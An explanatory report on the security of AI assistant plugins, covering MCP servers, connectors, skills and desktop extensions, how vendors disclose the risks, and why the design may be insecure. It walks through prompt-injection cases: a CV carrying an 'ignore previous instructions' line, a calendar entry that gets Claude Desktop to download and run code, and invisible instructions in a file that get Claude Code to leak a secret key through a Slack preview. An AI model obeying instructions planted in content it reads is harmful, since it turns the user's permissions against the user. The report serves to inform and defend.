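# Insecure plugin ecosystems for AI assistants and what users understand of the risks

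## What assistant plugins are and what they can reach

A plugin for an AI assistant is an add-on that gives the assistant new tools or instructions. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT are built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, the model cannot open a calendar or send a message. It can only list the steps for the user, who becomes the model's "hands", as *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) puts it. With the right plugins installed, the assistant can carry out such steps itself, for example by searching a mailbox, rewriting a spreadsheet or running a program on the user's computer.

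Vendors offer these add-ons as extensions, connectors, skills and MCP servers, but the names mean different things in different products. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *@Skills*, found that a "plugin" contains skills in one coding assistant, is a separate category alongside skills in another, and is one of seven kinds of extension in a third. In its broad sense, "plugin" covers all of these add-ons. Many plugins now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 that lets assistants discover and call outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. Despite the name, it may be a small program on the user's own laptop.

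### How a request becomes an action

The model and the plugin communicate through a host program, which is the application the user sees. The specification for the Model Context Protocol standard, *Tools* (2026), illustrates this exchange with a weather service.

Before the user asks anything, the host requests a list of tools from the server. The server returns each tool's name (such as get_weather), a description ("Get current weather information for a location") and a schema listing the tool's arguments, in this case only a city name or zip code. The host adds this information to the model's context, the text the model works from.

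Suppose the user then asks whether it is warm in New York. The model has the question and the tool descriptions in its context, and it produces a short structured text that names get_weather and gives "New York" as the location. The model does not run the tool itself. The host reads that text and sends the call to the server, whose code looks up the weather. The server returns the result as text, 72°F and partly cloudy, and the host adds it to the context. The model then writes its reply or calls another tool, so one request can set off a long chain of calls. The sequence is the same for a tool that deletes mail.

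The model chooses a tool largely by matching the user's request against the tool's description. The plugin's developer writes that description, and users often do not see all of it. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) examined ChatGPT's first plugins, for which developers wrote one description for the model and another for people. The two were nearly identical for the travel site Kayak, but the format allowed them to differ. Developers also write with the model's choice of tool in mind. Yin and colleagues found that the main skill from the payments company Stripe includes roughly 150 words on when the model should use it.

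The host determines whether the user sees anything between question and answer. The Model Context Protocol recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the host show the arguments before sending them. Both recommendations use "should", which in technical standards marks advice, rather than the obligatory "must". The protocol does not prescribe a particular interface. It also lets a server change its list of tools after the user has connected it.

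### Where the code runs

Most plugins provide the model with much the same things, a description of what is available and a way to request it. They differ far more in where their code runs and whose permissions it runs with. Anthropic offers all the main kinds, so its documentation for Claude can be used to compare them.

A remote connector links the assistant to a service on the internet. According to Anthropic's *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, Claude contacts the connector from Anthropic's cloud, even when the user is working in the desktop application. The user normally signs in through OAuth, which grants an application certain permissions without giving it the user's password. The connector can then read, create, change or delete data in the user's account, as far as those permissions allow. Some company connectors instead use a shared key, which gives every employee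 who uses the connector the same access.

A local MCP server is a program that runs on the user's own machine, where it may have access to files and a shell, the text interface for giving commands to the operating system. A desktop extension is a local server packaged for easy installation. Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB* describes it as a zip archive that holds the server and a manifest, a file listing its tools and settings. The user double-clicks the archive to install it. Anthropic's stated reasons for developers to choose this format include direct access to the file system, control of desktop applications, and authentication through browser sessions where the user is already signed in.

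A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* explains that only the skill's name and description are in the model's context at the start. When a request matches the skill, the model reads the instructions. If these mention a script, the model runs it and receives only the output, so it can run a program without having read the code. A skill without scripts can also do harm, because its instructions can direct the model to use tools the assistant already has.

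A bundled plugin, which Anthropic simply calls a "plugin", combines several of these parts. Anthropic's *Use plugins in Claude* lists skills, connectors and sub-agents (additional model instances that handle part of a task). Some bundles also include hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) or a local MCP server.

| Kind | Where its code runs | Whose permissions it uses | What it can reach |
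|---|---|---|---|
| Remote connector | On the provider's server | The user's account with the service, or a shared key | Mail, documents or records in that service; no files or shell on the user's computer |
| Local MCP server | On the user's computer | The user's, as for any program the user starts | Files, shell, installed applications, the network; mail on the computer or through saved logins |
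| Desktop extension | On the user's computer | The same as a local MCP server | The same as a local MCP server, after a simpler installation |
| Skill | Wherever the assistant runs code: a vendor's container or the user's computer | Those of that environment | In Anthropic's API container, files but no network; in Claude Code on the user's computer, files, shell and network; in either, the assistant's other tools |
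| Bundled plugin | In several places, depending on its parts | The user's account for connectors, the user's own rights for local parts | Everything its parts can reach |

The same bundle can therefore do much more in one application than in another. In an ordinary chat, Claude skips the hooks and local servers, but in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, the whole bundle runs on the user's computer. Anthropic saves plugins added on the web to the user's account, and Claude Code downloads them the next time the user starts it while signed in. Someone who added a bundle for its writing advice may later have its programs on their laptop too.

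Plugins can also reach more in combination than they can individually. The model may have tools from many plugins in a single conversation, so text that arrives through a mail connector can prompt it to call a local server that runs commands, even though the connector itself has no access to the shell.

### Least privilege and the sandbox

Least privilege, a long-standing principle in computer security, means that a program gets only the access its task needs. A weather tool, for example, needs one network address and none of the user's files. For connectors, the Model Context Protocol guidance is for developers to start with a small set of low-risk permissions and request more when an operation first requires them. A sandbox can enforce least privilege by limiting which files, programs and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system or a surrounding program usually maintains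 these limits, which must hold even if the program inside misbehaves.

Model Context Protocol (2025) likened the desktop extension format to the packages that install extensions in Chrome. The comparison is fair for installation, but an installed Chrome extension runs inside the browser, which checks the extension's requests against its declared permissions. Those permissions can be broad, and an extension with access to every website can read the user's webmail. By default, though, it cannot read files on the disk, and it can start another program only if the user has separately installed a helper for it.

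A local MCP server does not run in a sandbox unless someone builds one. Anthropic tells companies that desktop extensions can access "only what the user can access". For most people, that includes all their documents, their saved credentials and the ability to run other programs, but not administrator rights. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the usual channel between the host and a local server "is not a sandbox" and that a malicious server can execute any code because the user has run it.

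A desktop extension can let the user choose, at installation, which folders it may use. Anthropic explains that Claude Desktop then passes the user's choice to the server as configuration. A server that follows this setting will keep to those folders, but the setting is not a sandbox and does not stop a malicious or faulty server from opening others. Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that hosts launch local servers in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network, and let users grant more access where needed.

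### Prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, is an attack on the assistant that needs no flaw in any plugin's code. The attacker places text where the assistant will read it, such as a web page, an email or a shared file, and the model follows it as if it were the user's instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter using a model to score a CV. The candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application.

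Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the form's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database treats them as data whatever they contain. A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's rules, the user's question, the tool descriptions and the body of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next.

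Developers put markers around the user's turn and the tool's output, and they train models to give the user's words priority. This makes attacks harder, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) such labels "do not create a hard security boundary". An experiment in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests why. Researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role markers and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to detect which role the model was assigning to the text. Because only the markers varied, the probe could not learn to rely on style. When the researchers then looked at text whose style conflicted with its marker, the role the probe detected matched the style. The model represents text that sounds like a user's command as a user's command, and gives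 it a user's authority, even when the marker identifies it as something else.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same form and have no enforced separation between them. This is because the shared representation does not reliably preserve where text came from, untrusted text enters the same computation that steers the model's behaviour, and finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways to phrase one instruction. The theorem does not establish how rare successful attacks can become. It also does not apply to limits outside the model, such as a sandbox, which hold regardless of what the model has been led to attempt.

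David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" because of the same weakness. A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on that party's behalf. At worst, then, an injection lets an attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the assistant's tools. That is very little if the assistant can only look up the weather, but in the calendar attack on Claude Desktop, text in an event led the assistant to run commands on the user's computer. Plugins can also deliver an injection themselves, since their descriptions and results enter the context, and Anthropic warns its users that malicious servers may include hidden instructions.

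### The meaning of "insecure by design"

Most security problems in software are bugs, where a program does something its developers did not intend. For instance, a host might fail to check a web address supplied by a plugin before opening it, and so let the plugin run a command. The developers can patch the host to add the check without removing any of the product's functions. "Insecure by design" describes a product whose functions let an attacker do harm even when they work as intended. A patch cannot fix that without removing or restricting one of those functions.

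The phrase comes from industrial control systems. Peterson (2013) recounts that the security firm Digital Bond coined it during Project Basecamp, which examined programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery in factories and power plants. These controllers would accept a stop command, or an entirely new program, from anyone who could reach them over the network. When many people in the industry objected to Digital Bond publishing vulnerabilities, Peterson answered that these were documented features, which anyone could find in the protocol specification or the user manual. Even if a vendor fixed a flaw in a controller's web page, an attacker could still use those features to load a new program.

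Peterson calls a product insecure by design when its vendor has deliberately added a feature that gives an attacker control. He distinguishes this from carelessness, such as poor testing and outdated software libraries, which are real deficiencies but lead to bugs. He considers most cases straightforward but accepts that a few features are open to argument.

Whether assistant plugins fit what Peterson had in mind is debatable, while the controllers clearly did. A controller obeyed strangers' commands because it did not check who sent them. An assistant has a known user, who often installed the plugin specifically for file or shell access. Attackers get in because the model cannot reliably tell whose text it is reading, a weakness that no vendor documents as a feature and no patch removes. The local server on its own does what its manual describes, but when it is combined with a model that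 reads strangers' mail, it gives those strangers a possible route to the user's files. That combination is much closer to Peterson's idea.

### From ChatGPT plugins to OpenClaw

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023, and by August its store held 799 of them. Each ran on its developer's own server, and ChatGPT sent that server the data a request seemed to need. In an early security evaluation that summer, Iqbal and colleagues listed the ways plugins, users and the platform could attack one another, then examined the manifests and interface specifications of 268 plugins and installed those that looked suspicious. They found plugins that could collect users' login details, take over a conversation through their descriptions, or capture requests meant for a competitor. The evaluation did not establish that developers had used these capabilities against anyone. OpenAI reviewed plugins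 before listing them and required them to ask for confirmation before changing a user's data, but Iqbal and colleagues judged the restrictions insufficient and the review "frail".

MCP, which followed in 2024, brought plugins onto the user's own machine. Its servers at first ran only locally, and installing one meant editing configuration files and resolving software conflicts by hand, which kept most people without technical training away. Anthropic introduced desktop extensions in 2025 to remove this obstacle, and wrote that local servers could now reach "millions of users with just one click". In November of that year, the format became part of the MCP project so that other companies' assistants could use it too. Remote servers had also arrived by then, and the July 2026 version of the standard made them easier to run at scale because each request now carries all the information needed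 to handle it, so any copy of a server can answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Skills spread even faster, because publishing one takes little more than a text file. Anthropic presented the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* and released it as an open standard in December 2025. Yin and colleagues counted 56,804 skills in public code repositories in July 2026. Marketplaces are just as easy to start. According to Anthropic's *Customize Claude Code with plugins*, anyone can host one for Claude Code using a repository or web address with a correctly formatted index file.

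OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that first appeared in November 2025, combines most of these developments. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 330,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own device and works with models from several companies. It runs continuously, takes requests through messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, and keeps a memory between conversations. Its built-in tools can reach the file system, the command line and the web browser. Users extend it with skills written by strangers, and some of the skills on its marketplace, ClawHub, have been malicious.

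## What vendors disclose about plugin risks, and where users meet it

Vendors warn in writing about most of the dangers described above, including prompt injection. A warning can disclose a capability, meaning what a plugin can do, such as run commands or delete mail. It can also disclose a threat, meaning how someone could turn that capability against the user, for instance by hiding instructions in a document. It may also include advice, such as to refuse a permission.

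Each disclosure is of limited use without the others. Someone who knows that a plugin can run commands but has never heard of prompt injection will probably ask only whether the developer is honest, and overlook the danger that a stranger's email could contain instructions the assistant follows.

### What the warnings tell users

Vendors disclose capabilities fairly consistently. Custom connectors may link Claude to services Anthropic has not verified, and Anthropic tells people who add one that Claude will be able to access the service and take action in it. OpenAI says in *ChatGPT Developer mode* that this setting, which lets users connect remote MCP servers of their choice to ChatGPT, supports "all tools, both read and write". The Chinese company DeepSeek acknowledges in its *Safe Use Policy* that Harness, its open-source assistant for coding and office work, can run code and carry out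 actions on the user's computer.

Wording can make the same kind of access sound broad or limited. Anthropic writes that desktop extensions run "with your user permissions" and can access "only what you can access". Claude Code's bundled plugins also run on the user's computer, and Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, writes that they have "full access to your terminal, local files, and environment variables". (Environment variables are settings in which developers often keep passwords and keys.) Both descriptions are accurate, but Anthropic's "only" makes broad access sound limited.

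Anthropic adds that an extension sends no data unless its developer designed it to. This offers little reassurance about malicious extensions, because their developers would design them to send data. Anthropic names no threats in the passage on extensions and gives individual users no advice there. But on the same page, it lists nine precautions for remote connectors, which cannot reach the user's files or shell.

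Vendors name prompt injection more often than any other threat. DeepSeek describes it most plainly, saying that the assistant "may execute commands embedded in content" even when they conflict with its task. A reader can understand this without knowing the technical term. OpenAI lists prompt injection, malicious servers that try to steal information, and model mistakes that could destroy data.

On its help page for custom connectors, Anthropic attributes hidden instructions to malicious MCP servers and advises users to connect only to servers they trust. This omits an important case, since a trustworthy mail server could still deliver a message in which a stranger has hidden instructions.

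Much of the vendors' advice depends on the user's continued attention. Of Anthropic's nine precautions for remote connectors, only two directly change a setting that stays in effect without it: turning off unused connectors and blocking unneeded tools. The others require the user to trust the right organisations, review requests carefully, be aware of prompt injection or monitor what happens.

OpenClaw publishes security assessments of individual plugins. On its plugin hub, ClawHub, it warns that a favourable result does not rule out risk and tells users to review the access a plugin requests. *Use DeepSeek TUI CLI as an autonomous code assistant* (2026), an assessment on ClawHub, is labelled "Pass" and reports no findings, but the text below the label explains that the skill hands work to a program that has full access to the file system and can run any shell command. The label means only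 that there was no sign of malice, but a hurried user could easily take it to mean that the skill's access is limited.

| Vendor and subject | Risk named | Short wording | Where it appears | Does the user meet it before granting access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, custom connectors (November 2026) | Unverified services, hidden instructions, tools that change | "Malicious MCP servers may include hidden instructions" | Help page, below the setup steps, with a shorter notice near the top | Only by reading the help page |
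| Anthropic, desktop extensions (October 2026) | None; the text describes access | "runs locally with your user permissions" | Near the end of a documentation page | Only by reading the page; installation includes a preview and a confirmation |
| OpenAI, developer mode (June 2026) | Prompt injection, destructive mistakes, theft by malicious servers | "It's powerful but dangerous" | Developer documentation, under an "Elevated risk" label | Only by reading the documentation; setup includes a box confirming trust |
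| Model Context Protocol, human approval (2026) | Tool calls that the user may want to refuse | A person should always be able to refuse a tool call | Technical specification for developers | Not directly; it depends on the host's approval prompts |
| OpenClaw, plugin assessment (2026) | Danger that a scan has missed | "a benign verdict does not guarantee the plugin is risk-free" | Security audit page for the plugin | Only by opening that page before installing |
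| DeepSeek, Harness (August 2026) | Commands hidden in content, access to the computer | "may execute commands embedded in content" | Separate policy page on its website | Only by finding the policy |

Nearly all these warnings omit how often attacks get past the vendor's protections. Anthropic mentions "built-in protections" against prompt injection and DeepSeek mentions "basic safeguards", but neither gives a failure rate alongside the warning. Someone who reads only the warning cannot tell whether one attack in ten succeeds or one in a million.

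The vendors also say little about what plugins can do in combination. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* quotes a warning for Claude that comes closer to addressing this. It says an attacker could trick Claude into sending out information from its context, including data that arrived through MCP.

### Where users meet the warnings

Anthropic has moved its detailed advice on the risks of custom connectors further down the page. In October 2025, *Getting Started with Custom Connectors Using Remote MCP* had a section near the top, marked with a warning triangle, that advised users to add connectors only from trusted organisations and to review Claude's requests to use tools. By November 2026, only a short notice remained near the top, and the detailed advice came after the instructions for adding, enabling and removing a connector. Someone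 who stops reading once the connector works will see that Claude can take actions, but will miss the explanation of hidden instructions.

The setup steps Anthropic lists cover the connector's name, address and sign-in method. The user then usually goes through an OAuth screen, which shows the permissions the server is requesting. The user can still refuse at this point, but the screen does not explain how text from a third party could influence Claude's use of those permissions.

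In company accounts, a custom connector usually carries the label "Custom", which helps employees distinguish it from those in Anthropic's directory. If the connector's address is on a domain that matches a service in the directory, the label disappears and the connector appears with that service's name and branding. It still leads to whatever address the company's administrator entered.

OpenAI's bluntest warning is in its developer documentation, which calls developer mode "powerful but dangerous" and says it is intended for people who know how to configure and test such tools safely. The switch is in ChatGPT's advanced settings, so few people are likely to turn it on by accident. To add a server, the user must then tick a box labelled "I trust this application", according to a setup guide by ToolMesh. The user sees this box before access is granted, but it doesn't help them decide whether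 to trust the application.

After setup, users see approval prompts more often than any other warning. Each host designs its own, and ChatGPT's developer mode asks for approval by default before any action that changes data. OpenAI relies on a hint from the server to identify tools that only read data, and treats tools without the hint as able to write. A dishonest developer could therefore try to avoid the prompt by marking a tool that writes data as read-only. OpenAI explains the mechanism but doesn't mention this possibility.

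Claude's Research feature, which searches many sources for one question, can call connector tools without further approval. Anthropic advises that, before starting Research, users disable tools that can change data. This warning is unusually practical because it links a specific danger to a setting, but users have to find it near the end of the help page.

### DeepSeek's notice for Harness

DeepSeek's policy for Harness contains some of the strongest advice of any vendor here. DeepSeek first recommends running the assistant in a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files) or in a container with limited privileges. Either can serve as a sandbox. It also advises users to keep confidential information away from the assistant, require human approval for significant changes, and install only reviewed plugins from trusted sources.

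Most users probably see other pages before the Safe Use Policy. On its product page in October 2026, DeepSeek invited visitors to download Harness and then install plugins or create them through chat. The foot of the page linked to a privacy policy and terms of use, but not to the Safe Use Policy. When Harness launched in August, DeepSeek put a warning in capital letters in the README, the introductory page of the code repository, but the warning was about compatibility with later versions. By October, the README also pointed readers to a safety notice to review before running the program, according to EveryDev.ai's *DeepSeek Harness* (2026).

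The program also shows its own message. DeepakNess' *Trying the New DeepSeek Harness* reports that the first launch brought up an "internal testing warning" and then a request for the key that connects Harness to DeepSeek's models.

Users can follow the advice to install reviewed plugins only if someone reviews them. In mid-August, noze's *DeepSeek Harness* found no registry, signing or list of approved plugins in the documentation. Users installed a plugin by pointing Harness to a GitHub repository. DeepSeek's link to "Community plugins" led to a GitHub tag, which anyone can add to any repository without DeepSeek's approval.

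*我们拆了 1.1 万个 DeepSeek Harness 插件，发现官方几乎没有建立插件治理机制*, published by the Chinese technology news site Leiphone on 1 September 2026, examined GitHub repositories tagged as DeepSeek Harness plugins. About 11,000 repositories carried the tag by 25 August. The fourth in GitHub's default ranking was a CV builder from 2020, six years older than Harness. Its developer had simply added the tag. Someone had checked the repositories individually and published a list of 1,883 rejections, 93% of them because Harness could not install the repository as a plugin. A user looking for a reviewed plugin would have had to do much of this checking alone or rely on unofficial lists.

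Leiphone also tested the three permission levels that users see inside Harness ("read-only", "workspace-write" and "danger-full-access"). Its reporters installed a small test plugin in the normal way and had it attempt nine operations at each level. All nine succeeded at every level, including "read-only", the strictest.

This problem is in some ways worse than a missing warning, because a user who selects "read-only" has good reason to believe that nothing can change their files. The virtual machine that DeepSeek recommends would still confine a plugin to the files and keys the user had put inside it. But DeepSeek makes that recommendation on a separate web page, while its pictures of Harness show the permission level right below the box where the user types.

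Leiphone said it could not find a channel for reporting security problems in the repository and documentation, but DeepSeek's policy does give an email address for them. If journalists who spent days on the plugin system overlooked it, ordinary users are unlikely to find it.

By 4 November, DeepSeek's Harness had 1.54 million daily users and about 35,000 third-party plugins, and roughly 60% of active users had created or installed at least one, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026). DeepSeek plans to launch an official marketplace and improve plugin security.

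### What it takes to follow a warning

Vendors often ask users to watch for suspicious behaviour. For example, Privacy International quotes a Claude warning that recommends monitoring the assistant and stopping it "if you see it using or accessing data unexpectedly".

In Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory*, a developer asks Claude Code to analyse a file of source code. Hidden instructions in the file lead Claude to open another file where the developer keeps secret keys. Claude then puts a key in a link and posts the link to the messaging service Slack, using a server that Anthropic had published. Slack automatically visits the link to prepare a preview, which sends the key to the attacker.

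To prevent this, the developer would first have to be watching and able to see the details of each tool call, not just a line such as "reading files". ChatGPT's developer mode shows the full input and output of each call only if the user expands them. Approval prompts can force a pause, unless the user has already allowed the tool to run without asking.

The attacker wrote the instructions in Unicode characters that are invisible to people but readable by the model, so reading the source code beforehand would not have helped. According to Embrace The Red, Anthropic does not consider it a security vulnerability that its models follow instructions hidden this way.

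The developer would then have to decide what counts as "unexpectedly". Coding assistants often have legitimate reasons to open configuration files, so the first sign might look like ordinary work. Recognising the next sign requires knowing that a Slack message could leak the key even if it went to the developer's own workspace, because the preview contacts an outside server.

The developer also has very little time to notice the wrong file, understand the danger and stop Claude before it posts the link. Stopping Claude after Slack has fetched the preview does not undo the leak of the key. A security specialist with a full log could probably reconstruct the attack afterwards, but to follow the warning, an ordinary user must recognise the attack as it happens.

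Advice to monitor changes in a plugin's tools is similarly hard to follow. Anthropic points out that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time. To notice a small change in a description, a user would need the earlier version, and many users never saw the full description. ChatGPT's developer mode makes this slightly easier, because the user refreshes an app to fetch new tools and can inspect them then.

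### Privacy International's criticism

Privacy International, a British campaign group, argues that such warnings wrongly put the burden on users. Companies sell connectors on the promise that an assistant will do work for users, then tell users to supervise that work. Privacy International compares permission screens to cookie banners, which have taught people to click whatever gets them to the page, and expects many users to grant permanent access for the same reason. It wants companies to settle who bears the risk before they promote assistants' ability to change data in other services.

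The group also complains that vendors hide warnings in documentation. This criticism fits DeepSeek's policy better than it fits OpenAI's prominent risk label, and it leaves open whether users would read a more visible warning. The objection to monitoring is stronger because it applies even to users who have read all the documentation. In the Slack example, a careful user could follow the advice and still lose the key.

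A warning can protect people who never see it, because security specialists and company administrators read the documentation and set limits for everyone else. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes this approach for custom plugins in organisations. An administrator adds the plugin, which helps keep ordinary users from adding unvetted ones by accident, and each employee then links their own account. OpenAI asks administrators to watch for prompt injection, destructive errors, malicious servers and misleading plugin interfaces, which is more reasonable to ask of someone whose job includes security than of an ordinary user.

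Administrators can also replace some of this vigilance with settings. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes controls that make a ChatGPT app read-only or disable any actions its developer adds later. With the second option, administrators no longer depend on employees to notice a dangerous new tool. Microsoft 365 Copilot lets administrators disable individual data sources or make them available to some users before others. Disclosure also helps outside researchers, who can test whether published permission levels are accurate, as Leiphone did with Harness.

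The reply works well for organisations with a competent administrator, but defaults matter even there. According to PromptArmor, ChatGPT apps are on by default in the Business plan and off by default in the Enterprise and Education plans. If a Business administrator never checks the settings, the apps stay available.

The reply is much weaker for individuals. OpenAI also offers developer mode on its Plus and Pro plans, where one person turns it on, judges the server and approves its actions. Anthropic allows a custom connector even on a free account, and anyone can download Harness. These users have no administrator to act on the warnings for them, so their protection depends largely on the limits and defaults the vendor sets.

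## The case that the design itself is insecure

Many security researchers think clearer warnings and better settings do not fix the main problem, because a plugin attack can succeed even when no component is faulty. Vendors design assistants to read other people's text and to call tools with the user's permissions, and they acknowledge that malicious instructions in that text, known as prompt injection, can make an assistant misuse those tools.

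On this view, a patch cannot remove the danger, because every program in such an attack works as its developers intended. A warning may persuade someone not to install a plugin, but it does not protect people who install it anyway.

### The calendar attack on Claude Desktop

*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published by LayerX on 9 February 2026, describes an attack that closely fits this argument. The user in the demonstration had connected Claude Desktop to Google Calendar and installed Desktop Commander, an extension that can run commands on the computer. The attacker needed only an entry in the user's calendar, which can arrive as an invitation. The entry contained instructions in ordinary language, not hidden or disguised, to download code from a public repository and run it.

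The user then asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". A human assistant would probably have looked for scheduling conflicts. Claude read the events through the calendar connector, treated the entry's text as a task, and called Desktop Commander to carry it out. The attacker's code then ran on the user's computer with access to files and saved credentials, and no approval prompt appeared at any point.

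Each part worked as documented. The connector returned the text of an event, the extension ran a command, and Claude chose tools to carry out a vague request. Handling vague requests is much of what people want from an assistant.

LayerX put the attack's reach at more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions, but did not explain how it reached either number. Geordie AI, another security vendor, points out that Claude Desktop cannot run code when first installed, so a user must have added and enabled both components. Fewer people may therefore be exposed to this exact attack than LayerX estimated, but more could have a similar pair of plugins, since an email or a shared document can carry the same text.

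LayerX also gave the flaw 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how much damage could follow. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, set the score himself, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. The score looks slightly too high, because under CVSS 3.0 a flaw can score 10 only if the attack requires no action from any user, and here the user has to ask Claude to deal with the calendar.

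LayerX's account of the attack is credible, although the company sells browser security products and so has a commercial interest in alarming findings about AI tools that reach beyond the browser. In CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026), Anthropic and the outside experts disagreed about who was at fault, but none of them disputed the facts.

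### Anthropic's reply

LayerX reported the attack to Anthropic, which declined to change the product, saying the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", its account of which attacks the product should withstand. Anthropic described MCP in Claude Desktop as a local development tool whose users choose which servers to run and what to permit. A spokesperson told Infosecurity Magazine that the targeted user must have "intentionally installed these tools and granted permission to run them without prompts". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability* reports that Anthropic gave a similar answer in a dispute over how MCP starts local servers, calling that behaviour "expected".

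The attack succeeded without a confirmation prompt only because the user had earlier allowed the tools to run without one, which narrows LayerX's claim. A user who still approved each command would at least have had a chance to refuse the download.

Those who blame the design can answer that the user approved each tool but not the passing of data from one to the other. Someone who lets Desktop Commander run without approval prompts has probably decided that Claude may run commands for tasks they set, and someone who connects a calendar has decided that Claude may read their appointments. Neither decision allows Claude to run commands written by whoever sends an invitation. LayerX found no fixed rule in Claude Desktop that stopped calendar text from reaching the tool that runs commands.

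The label "local development tool" also fits poorly with Anthropic's aim of bringing desktop extensions to people without technical training. Geordie AI notes that one-click installation makes it easy to accumulate extensions without a security review, and that a marketplace listing may lead people to assume someone has vetted them.

As of October 2026, extensions still ran with the user's permissions, according to Anthropic's documentation, but the protection around the model had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that many of the company's products now run probes, which check what a tool returns for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. It reports separate results for coding, screen control and browsing, but none for desktop extensions, so its figures do not show whether LayerX's calendar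 entry would still work.

### Bugs that Anthropic fixed

In 2025, the security firm Koi found a more ordinary fault in three of Anthropic's own extensions, those for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes. The fault let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Together the three extensions had more than 350,000 downloads.

The fault was a command injection, which closely resembles SQL injection. To open a web page, the Chrome extension built a short script with the page's address between quotation marks. It did not check the address itself for quotation marks, so a specially written address could end the quoted part early, and the computer would run the rest as a command. An attacker could put such an address on a web page and wait for Claude to read the page while answering an innocent question.

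Anthropic confirmed the bugs and rated their severity 8.9 out of 10. Koi reported them on 3 July 2025, and Anthropic released the full fix on 28 August. The new version escapes special characters, so the computer treats the whole address as an address. The fix did not remove any features users wanted, and the extension can still open web pages.

The Chrome bug and the calendar attack could do similar damage, and both began with text that Claude read on the user's behalf. Only the Chrome bug had a fix that didn't change what the product does. Escaping stray characters would not fix Desktop Commander, because its purpose is to run commands. The 2025 fix for the Chrome bug did not prevent prompt injection. A web page might still get Claude to open a link in Chrome, but the link could no longer carry a command.

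### How the paths multiply

The calendar attack used one plugin that reads text from outsiders and one that can take actions. Most people who use plugins seriously have several of each. With *r* plugins of the first kind and *a* of the second, an instruction that enters through any of the first may reach any of the second, so there are *r* × *a* possible attack paths.

Suppose a user has four readers, for mail, calendar, shared documents and team chat, and three actors, for running commands, changing files and posting to a website. That gives 4 × 3 = 12 paths. If the user adds one plugin that both reads and acts, such as a project tracker in which customers file complaints and the assistant writes replies, there are five readers and four actors, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 paths.

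Adding the tracker created eight new paths. Four run from the old readers to the tracker, three from the tracker to the old actors, and one starts and ends in the tracker. If every plugin can both read and act, *n* plugins give *n*² paths, so ten plugins would give a hundred.

The tracker's developer could document the path that stays inside the tracker. The other 19 paths each cross from one plugin to another, and no plugin's documentation describes them, because its developer does not know what else the user has installed. The calendar connector's documentation can accurately describe reading events, and Desktop Commander's can do the same for running commands, without either mentioning that a calendar invitation might cause a program to run. Only the host has the full list of installed plugins. It could warn about risky pairs or block the flow of text between them, though blocking it would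 make the assistant less useful.

The count leaves out some paths. Many assistants can search the web without a plugin, and search results are outside text, so a user whose only plugin runs commands already has one path. An instruction may also pass through several tools, or be stored in the assistant's memory until a later conversation.

It is also hard for users to tell which plugins belong in *a*. Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* includes a May 2026 post describing an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an assistant that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images stored on outside websites, and an image's address could include a link that opened one of the user's files without a password. When the user opened the email, their computer requested the image, which sent the link to the attacker. A careful user would probably not have considered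 it dangerous to let the assistant email them.

### The confused deputy and the lethal trifecta

David C sees in language models the "confused deputy" problem, which the programmer Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, and users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the system's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

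The compiler followed its instructions and the permission system enforced its rules. The fault was that the compiler acted for both the system and the user and could not keep their permissions apart. Hardy's solution was for users to give the compiler permission to write to a file along with the file's name. The compiler would then write the debugging output with the user's permission, and the trick would fail.

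Claude was the deputy in the calendar attack. It had the user's permission to run commands and used it on behalf of the person who sent the invitation. Hardy's solution is difficult to apply here because the model has processed the user's request and the calendar entry together by the time it chooses a tool. The host receives a call to run a command but can't reliably tell from the call whether the user or the sender prompted it.

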